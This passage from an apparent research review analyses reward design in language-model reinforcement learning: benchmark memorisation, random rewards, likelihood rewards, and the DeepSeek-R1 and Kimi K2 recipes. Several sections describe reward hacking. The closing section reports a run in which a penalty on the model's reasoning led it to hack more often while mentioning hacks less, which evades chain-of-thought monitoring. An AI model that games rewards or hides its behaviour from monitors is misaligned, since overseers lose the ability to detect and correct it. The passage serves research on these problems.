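Another possibility is that training brings out answers the model has already seen. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* by giving models the beginning of a benchmark question and checking whether they could complete it word for word. Given only "For how many positive integers $n > 1$ is", Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the question, which is about when $2^{24}$ is an $n$th power, and then solved it correctly. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model completed exactly when given the first 60% of the text.

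| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. It had probably seen the questions before. This casts doubt on many gains reported for Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024, including those in the majority-vote experiments, though results on Minerva seem more reliable.

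If memory is the cause, random rewards should fail on new questions. To test this, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic expressions of five or ten steps and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of each length. Rewarding accurate answers improved performance steadily, while rewarding wrong answers made it collapse. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains at five steps that faded at ten. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

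The clipping and memory explanations can both be true, since Wu and colleagues use clipping to explain how training favours a memorised answer. Besides being new to the model, their clean test differs from MATH-500 in that it consists of long calculations with answers such as 8586.00036544592. A model that rarely gets such problems right might fail to benefit from random rewards for that reason alone.

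### Strong models and ready models

Chen and colleagues think that this kind of strength is what matters. Suppose $n_c$ of the $G$ responses in a group are correct. They measure the damage as the advantage that correct responses should have received but lose when coin tosses replace the true rewards. Before the division by the standard deviation, its average is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] = \frac{n_c\,(G - n_c)}{G}$$

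With 16 responses, this formula gives a loss of 4 if eight are correct and 3 if 12 are correct, so a model that is usually right loses less. But the loss is also 3 if only four are correct. The loss equals the total advantage that a perfect verifier would have given the correct responses, so with coin tosses their average advantage is zero, however strong the model is. The calculation may explain why strong models' scores fluctuate less under random rewards, but it doesn't explain why those scores rise.

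The experiments are more persuasive. Without clipping, a Llama model trained on a stronger reasoning model's output rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of random rewards, before training broke down at around step 150. It also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve in the same way. So the effect is not limited to Qwen, and exposure to the test questions is not enough to produce it. But Chen and colleagues note that the Llama model's base model and teacher both show signs of contamination on MATH-500, so memorization could still have contributed.

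The newest evidence avoids this problem by using generated questions. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took saved copies of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its original training and gave each copy 500 steps of reinforcement learning on synthetic arithmetic word problems. The average gains in points were:

| Copy of the model | Score before | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
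|---|---|---|---|
| Early in pre-training | – | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| End of pre-training | 2.5% | +79.5 | +4.3 |
| Shortly afterwards, on more selective data | 13.5% | – | +26.8 |

Neither memorised questions nor the quality of the responses alone can explain the last gain. When Mao and colleagues trained the two later copies on identical responses with identical random rewards, the older copy gained 0.6 points on average and the newer one 4.5. With a second set of responses, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. How much a model improves therefore depends partly on the model itself.

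That readiness may have little to do with learning mathematics. In another experiment, the team replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. The best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems, although the model had seen none in training. Without the instruction, no score exceeded 23%. The model probably learned to respond more usefully to the instruction. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that it may only have found a better way of producing answers it could already reach.

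The gains are also erratic. The average gain of 26.8 points came from four of eight runs that reached 59% or more. Across 12 copies from the later stage of training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) adds that the choice of training prompts should matter, because it determines which behaviours random rewards can reinforce. It also says random rewards do not improve OLMo 3's scores, whereas Mao and colleagues found large gains in some later copies of the model.

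No single explanation covers every result, and the role of clipping is still disputed. Most plausibly, random rewards can bring out a useful habit or a remembered answer in a model that is already close to producing it, much like the sharpening seen with label-free rewards. Comparisons of rewards should therefore subtract the gain from a random reward. On MATH-500, this leaves 7.7 points of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 29.1-point gain attributable to the information in correct answers.

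### Likelihood rewards on three model families

Yu and colleagues compared their likelihood reward, RLPR, with a rule-based reward on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. They trained the models on their non-mathematical questions, then tested them on four general benchmarks (MMLU-Pro, GPQA, TheoremQA and unused questions from the training source) and three mathematical ones (MATH-500, Minerva and AIME 2024).

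| Model | Training | General | Mathematics | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Before training | 24.3 | 14.2 | 19.9 |
| | Rule-based reward | 32.4 | 15.8 | 25.3 |
| | RLPR | 33.8 | 15.9 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Before training | 41.0 | 29.0 | 35.9 |
| | Rule-based reward | 44.4 | 30.6 | 38.5 |
| | RLPR | 48.5 | 34.0 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Before training | 44.9 | 35.7 | 40.9 |
| | Rule-based reward | 54.7 | 49.7 | 52.6 |
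| | General-Reasoner | 54.8 | 48.2 | 52.0 |
| | VeriFree | 52.6 | 45.0 | 49.4 |
| | RLPR | 56.1 | 50.3 | 53.6 |

(For untrained Llama, the individual scores average slightly more than the figures Yu and colleagues print, and the table uses the recalculated averages.)

For Qwen, the rules alone provide 11.7 of the 12.7 points that RLPR gains, so the likelihood reward adds about one point over rules. It adds less than one point for Gemma and nearly four for Llama. Qwen's gains also overstate what reinforcement learning adds, because the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same model scores 49.0% without any of this training.

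The Llama result is some of the best evidence that a likelihood reward itself produces gains, because random rewards rarely help Llama models and these models show little sign of having memorised the tests. RLPR outperforms rule-based rewards on Llama across all seven benchmarks. The largest gain, from 60.2% to 68.5%, is on questions from the same source as the training data, but the Minerva score also rises, from 35.2% to 39.0%.

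The comparisons with General-Reasoner and VeriFree are less controlled. General-Reasoner's training data included mathematics. Yu and colleagues reran VeriFree's published code on Qwen2.5-7B and kept its original questions because these worked better than their own. They also found VeriFree sensitive to the prompt format. When they tested three templates on a 3-billion-parameter model, one lowered VeriFree's average by 8.0 points at step 400, while RLPR reached about the same score with all three.

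### Binary and likelihood rewards on the same data

In *GeneralThinker*, Piao and Park compared the two rewards more cleanly, using the same data and testing procedure for both. They trained Qwen2.5 models on 21,204 questions from Nemotron-CrossThink and MATH, once with a binary reward and once with the log-probability of the reference answer as the reward.

| Test | Before training | Binary | Log-probability |
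|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science, average of seven | 28.76 | 31.48 | 31.49 |
| MMLU | 44.82 | 49.74 | 52.61 |
| MMLU-Redux | 45.35 | 51.02 | 53.77 |
| MMLU-Pro | 22.39 | 25.08 | 26.32 |
| SuperGPQA | 12.26 | 12.40 | 12.76 |
| General questions, average of the last four | 31.21 | 34.56 | 36.37 |

The two rewards tie on mathematics and science, and the log-probability reward leads by 1.8 points on general questions. This fits the idea that a likelihood reward helps most where answers are hard to check. But MMLU-Redux is a corrected selection of MMLU questions, so the two largest gains, on MMLU and MMLU-Redux, are partly the same improvement counted twice. On SuperGPQA, the difference is only about a third of a point.

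Part of the difference between rewards could also come from models learning the expected answer format rather than reasoning better. Piao and Park required the final answer to match the reference exactly, and their models scored between 14% and 21% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing among its usual four options. Many answers may therefore have been marked wrong because of their format.

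*GeneralThinker* also tries to give more credit to the useful parts of a chain of thought. It shows the policy the correct answer, then compares each reasoning token's probability with its probability under the reference policy, which doesn't see the answer. Tokens that fit the answer well get up to 10% more of the response's advantage, and tokens that fit it badly get up to 10% less.

Adjusting the credit given to tokens raised the average to 33.97% on mathematics and science and to 37.04% on general questions. More than half of the gain in mathematics and science comes from AMC 2023, where the score rose from 20% to 30%, or four more of the 40 problems. Without limits on how far a token's credit could change, the average on general questions fell to 34.31%, which is lower than with no adjustment. The idea looks promising, but the evidence for it is limited.

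### From mathematics to other subjects and back

Mathematics is the easiest subject to check, so a developer might hope to train on it alone and still improve in other subjects. Yu and colleagues' comparison includes a Qwen2.5-7B model from the SimpleRL-Zoo project, which was trained only on mathematics with a rule-based reward. It averaged 52.6% on the four general benchmarks, compared with 44.9% for the untrained model and 54.7% for a model trained on non-mathematical questions with rules. Mathematics alone thus produced nearly four-fifths of the gain that non-mathematical questions did.

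Transfer in the other direction is at least as strong.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B with a rule-based reward | MATH-500 | Minerva | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0 | 37.6 | 6.5 |
| Mathematics only (SimpleRL-Zoo) | 76.3 | 49.2 | 14.8 |
| Everything except mathematics | 76.5 | 54.9 | 17.7 |

The two trained models came from different projects, so the table doesn't prove that non-mathematical questions are better for mathematics. In a closer comparison, Yu and colleagues trained on the DAPO mathematics problems and got lower scores than with the non-mathematical set, 50.6% against 54.9% on Minerva and 50.3% against 52.2% on TheoremQA. The non-mathematical questions can still involve plenty of calculation, since their source includes physics and finance.

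The training subject still matters, though much of what transfers is probably the habit of working through a question and ending with a clear answer, which any subject can teach. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B averages 52.2% on the general benchmarks, almost the same as the model trained on mathematics. Specialised knowledge seems to transfer less well. In the *General-Reasoner* experiments, the model trained only on mathematics scored 4.4 points lower on SuperGPQA.

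Training can also damage skills outside its subject. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Llama-3.2-3B fell from 73.9% to 43.9% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, after training with an uncorrected noisy reward. *When Domains Interact*, a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, describes the effects of one subject on another as asymmetric and sensitive to the order of training.

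### Why the same model gets different scores

Yu and colleagues' comparison includes General-Reasoner's 7-billion-parameter model, but the scores there differ from Ma and colleagues' original results, even for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B.

| Benchmark | Ma and colleagues: before, after | Yu and colleagues: before, after |
|---|---|---|
| TheoremQA | 29.1, 45.3 | 41.4, 52.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.7, 58.9 | 45.3, 55.4 |

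On TheoremQA, one paper reports a gain of 16.2 points and the other reports 10.7 from the same training. A difference in grading is a likely reason for the gap. Yu and colleagues found that rule-based scoring made errors on anything other than multiple-choice questions, so they used a language model to grade and added GPT-4.1 for TheoremQA and Minerva. A more flexible grader should raise the untrained model's score most, because its answers are the least tidy, and so shrink the measured gain. The reported gains are closer on MMLU-Pro, where the answer is a letter.

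Small choices before grading can matter as much. According to Gupta and Joshi, the method of extracting the final answer alone can change a MATH score by up to 10 points. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template sharply lowered the base models' scores, and that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from training only restored the score it had without the template. Sampling settings also differ. Yu and colleagues used a temperature of 1 for Qwen and 0.6 for Llama and Gemma, while Piao and Park used greedy decoding. Scores from separate papers are therefore weak evidence of which reward is better, and even the gains are hard to compare.

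### The reliance on Qwen

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. This matters because Qwen models are unusual in a way that makes a weak reward look good. When Shao and colleagues tested TTRL's majority voting and a method that trains on a single example, both consistently improved Qwen models but often failed to improve models from other families. Moving to a newer Qwen model may not solve the problem, since Wu and colleagues found similar memorisation in Qwen3.

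The evidence for likelihood rewards is somewhat broader, because Yu et al., Kwiatkowski et al. and Tang et al. all trained Llama models. The evidence for rubric rewards comes more heavily from Qwen models, including the HealthBench and GPQA results in *Rubrics as Rewards*. HealthBench at least tests long medical answers, which a model can't produce just by recalling a number.

A convincing comparison of rewards would need these controls:

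- Train with a random reward and a format reward as well. A new reward should clearly beat both.
- Report the untrained model's best score over several prompts, including one with worked examples.
- Test on generated questions or on questions written after the model's training data ended, and check older benchmarks by asking the model to complete truncated questions.
- Use at least two model families, including one that random rewards do not improve.
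- Give every reward the same starting model, data and compute, and put equal effort into tuning each one.
- Grade all the models with the same named grader and sampling settings, and don't reuse the judge that supplied the training reward.
- Repeat each run with several random seeds, and report the average and the final score as well as the best one.
- Report pass@k and count the problems gained and lost. In one label-free experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, models lost 21.6% of problems and newly learned only 0.7%, while pass@1 stayed level or rose.
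- Include subjects that are missing from the training data, to see both transfer and damage.

Yu and colleagues tested several model families, but their main comparison has no random-reward run. Piao and Park kept the data fixed but used only Qwen2.5. Adding one random-reward run and one format-reward run per model to either experiment would show how much of the reported gain depends on having a reference answer.

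## Which rewards developers report using in large training runs

Most of the comparisons so far used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and a reward that works in such an experiment may fail in a longer run on a much larger model. Technical reports on released models describe the rewards developers chose when the quality of the whole model depended on them. The success of *DeepSeek-R1* made exact checks the standard reward for reasoning. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a wider mix of rewards, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI used to train a model with about a trillion parameters.

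| Kind of task | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and logic | Rules that check the final answer | Questions and puzzles with checkable answers |
| Code | Test cases | Unit tests |
| Following detailed instructions | – | Code for measurable constraints, a judge for the rest |
| Staying faithful to the context | – | Trained judge |
| Helpfulness and writing | Reward model | The model's own rankings against rubrics |
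| Safety | Reward model | Judge with a rubric |
| Language or length | Share of words in the target language | Penalty for exceeding a token limit |

Both companies use exact checks wherever a program can decide whether a response is right, and a model as grader for most other tasks.

### DeepSeek's limit on reward models

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero with rule-based rewards alone. The model reasoned well, but its chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it was weak at writing and open-domain questions. To make R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, ran reinforcement learning, and fine-tuned again on data that included other tasks. Finally, it ran a second stage of reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests.

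DeepSeek used two reward models for general requests. The first learned to score helpfulness from 66,000 pairs of responses. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged which response in each pair was better, four times in random order because a judge may favour whichever response comes first. DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear difference, and balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses so that the reward model wouldn't learn to score responses higher for being long. The second reward model learned to score safety from 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

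DeepSeek had kept reward models out of reasoning tasks because policies exploit them, and it also limited their use in the second stage. That stage lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek applied the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 because it found that longer training on them may lead to reward hacking. Stopping early leaves the reward's faults in place and ends training before the policy has learned to exploit them, so a stronger policy might need an earlier stop.

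To make the reasoning readable, DeepSeek also added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. For an English prompt, a 500-word chain with 450 English words earns 0.9. This is one of the few rewards in either report tested with an ablation, which compares training with and without the reward. The reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer the more readable reasoning.

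GRPO's division by the standard deviation may account for some of that loss. Suppose all four responses to a problem are correct and their language scores are 1, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.98. If correctness were the only reward, every advantage would be zero. Adding the language scores gives the first response an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58, the same as if only the first had been correct. On problems that the policy always or never solves, a 2% difference in language score can therefore have as much influence as the difference between a right and a wrong answer has on other problems.

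### How Kimi K2 grades itself

Moonshot's checkable tasks include science questions, Sudoku and competitive programming. For mathematics, science and logic, it kept only problems of moderate difficulty, judged by how often the fine-tuned model solved them. For software engineering, it turned bug reports and code changes from GitHub into environments with unit tests. Its system can run more than 10,000 of these sandboxed environments at once.

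Instructions are harder to check because they often combine measurable constraints with vaguer ones. Code can count the words in a response, but a judge model has to decide whether the tone suits a grieving customer. Moonshot also checks specifically for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction, since a judge model might accept the claim. A separate trained judge model checks responses sentence by sentence for factual claims that the context doesn't support.

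For creative writing and open-ended questions, Kimi K2 writes several responses to a prompt, then acts as a critic and ranks them by comparing pairs against a set of rubrics. Some criteria are general, such as clarity, natural conversation and an objective tone, and people wrote others for particular kinds of instruction. The critic must apply any criteria that Moonshot marks as mandatory, but can weigh the rest against its own preferences.

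Two further rules target reward hacking. A response must not open by complimenting the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is good. Moonshot may have seen a policy learn to praise its own responses, as one did in the earlier experiment with biased judges, but it doesn't describe a case.

A model's judgment of its own writing could easily drift during training. Moonshot therefore fine-tuned K2 on preference data before reinforcement learning, and kept updating the critic during training with the policy's latest responses to prompts whose answers can be checked exactly. These updates were meant to help the critic keep up with the policy, and to improve its judgment of open-ended work by improving its judgment of mathematics or code.

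Zhao and colleagues' results with a frozen scorer give some support for updating the grader, but it is a much larger assumption that what the grader learns on checkable tasks transfers to subjective ones. A critic that has learned to recognise wrong integrals may be no better at judging stories, and Moonshot reports no test of this. Moonshot credits the method with improvements in creative writing and in understanding what users want, but gives no results for a run without the method.

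Moonshot acknowledges that the policy may learn to sound certain when it shouldn't, because the rules discourage hedges such as "this may not be accurate" and favour a single clear recommendation. A more accurate critic wouldn't solve this, since it would only apply the same rules more consistently.

### Putting different rewards on one scale

All of Kimi K2's rewards feed into the same update. For each response $y_i$ to a prompt $x$, training minimises

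$$\left(r(x,y_i) - \bar{r}(x) - \tau \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^2$$

where $\bar{r}(x)$ is the group's mean reward, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the responses, and $\tau$ controls how far the new policy may move. The expression is zero when the response's probability has changed by a factor of $e^{(r-\bar{r})/\tau}$. If one of four responses is correct and $\tau$ is 0.5, the update aims to make that response about 4.5 times as likely and to reduce each wrong one to 61% of its former probability.

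Unlike GRPO, this method doesn't divide by the standard deviation. That avoids magnifying tiny differences, but it gives a grader whose scores range from 0 to 1 more influence than one whose scores range from 0.4 to 0.6, even if both rank responses equally well. Mixing exact checks with a critic's rankings therefore requires a common scale, and Moonshot doesn't explain how it chose one.

Moonshot also sets a token limit for each type of task, then truncates and penalises responses that exceed it. It says longer responses often aren't worth the extra tokens outside complex reasoning. Other developers also reward more than correctness. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) cites 2026 reports from Microsoft AI and Xiaomi in connection with rewards for style, consistency or length. The "binary reward" used to train a released model may therefore be only one of several reward terms.

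### Likelihood and label-free rewards

Neither DeepSeek's nor Moonshot's account of its main training run includes a likelihood reward, a majority-vote reward or a confidence reward. DeepSeek used majority voting when testing R1-Zero, which raised its AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%, but in training it rewarded answers for being correct. Two companies' reports can't establish that no developer uses these rewards, but the case for them rests on research experiments, the largest of which, by Tang and colleagues, used a model with 70 billion parameters.

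Kimi K2's self-critique comes closest to a label-free reward because the model judges its own work without a reference answer. But it depends on preference data, written criteria and regular correction from exact checks, while majority voting and self-certainty need none of these. Moonshot evidently didn't want to rely on the model's judgment alone, and the collapses in long label-free runs suggest that this was sensible.

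The absence of likelihood rewards is harder to interpret. Developers with working checks for mathematics and code may see little reason to replace them, and many general requests have no reference answer whose probability could serve as a reward. *K2-Think* (2025), which concerns a different model from Kimi K2, describes training on nearly 92,000 checkable prompts in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. Its developers chose to reward correctness directly because this is simpler and cheaper than training on preferences. That reason doesn't count against likelihood rewards, which don't need preferences either.

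A model's strong performance doesn't prove that its reward was the best available. Kimi K2 was the highest-ranked open model and fifth overall on the LMSYS Arena leaderboard in July 2025, based on over 3,000 blind user votes, but it had learned from 15.5 trillion tokens of text and a large fine-tuning dataset before any of these rewards applied. Moonshot tested it without an extended reasoning mode, so its results are weaker evidence about long chains of thought than DeepSeek's are.

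A count of published recipes would be a poor guide to which rewards the leading companies use, because developers choose what to publish. A company that tried a likelihood reward and dropped it would have little reason to say so. Some developers also disclose much less than DeepSeek and Moonshot. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* says the model was trained partly with "novel reinforcement learning techniques" for multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, but its description of that training doesn't name the reward.

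### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a reward-hacking penalty to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's safety report on the model. The run was small and not part of any production model.

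During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of actual hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it openly mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The model still mentioned most hacks in its reasoning, so much of the 61% fall probably came from it writing less about each one.

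The rewards in a simplified case show why this happens. Suppose a shortcut always passes the tests and earns 1, while an honest attempt passes 30% of the time. If discussing a shortcut in the reasoning costs 0.5, the average rewards are:

| What the policy does | Penalty on the reasoning | Penalty on the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Takes a shortcut and discusses it | 0.5 | 0.5 |
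| Takes a shortcut silently | 1 | 0.5 |

If the penalty depends on the reasoning, shortcuts that the reasoning doesn't mention earn the most, and a larger penalty wouldn't change that. If a check of the submitted solution triggers the penalty instead, leaving the shortcut out of the reasoning doesn't help, and a penalty above 0.7 makes honest attempts the best choice. This assumes that the check catches every shortcut, because any kind it misses still earns 1.

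A second Google run supports this explanation. In that run the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the amount of hacking-related language stayed roughly constant throughout training. Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

DeepSeek scored helpfulness only on the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, but scored safety on the whole response to catch harmful content anywhere in it. Scoring the reasoning for safety makes sense if users can read it, but it creates the same incentive as Google's penalty, because a policy can avoid a low score by leaving a harmful plan out of its reasoning and still acting on it. The language reward also applies to the reasoning, but its purpose is to change the wording itself, so the policy has no separate behaviour to hide.

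Google's result may not hold for every model or penalty. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* reports that in some earlier experiments models learned to hide their reasoning under this kind of pressure, while in others the reasoning stayed legible. Cheng notes that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their chains of thought. If Google's run used a Gemini model, the same penalty might cause less concealment in a model with weaker control.
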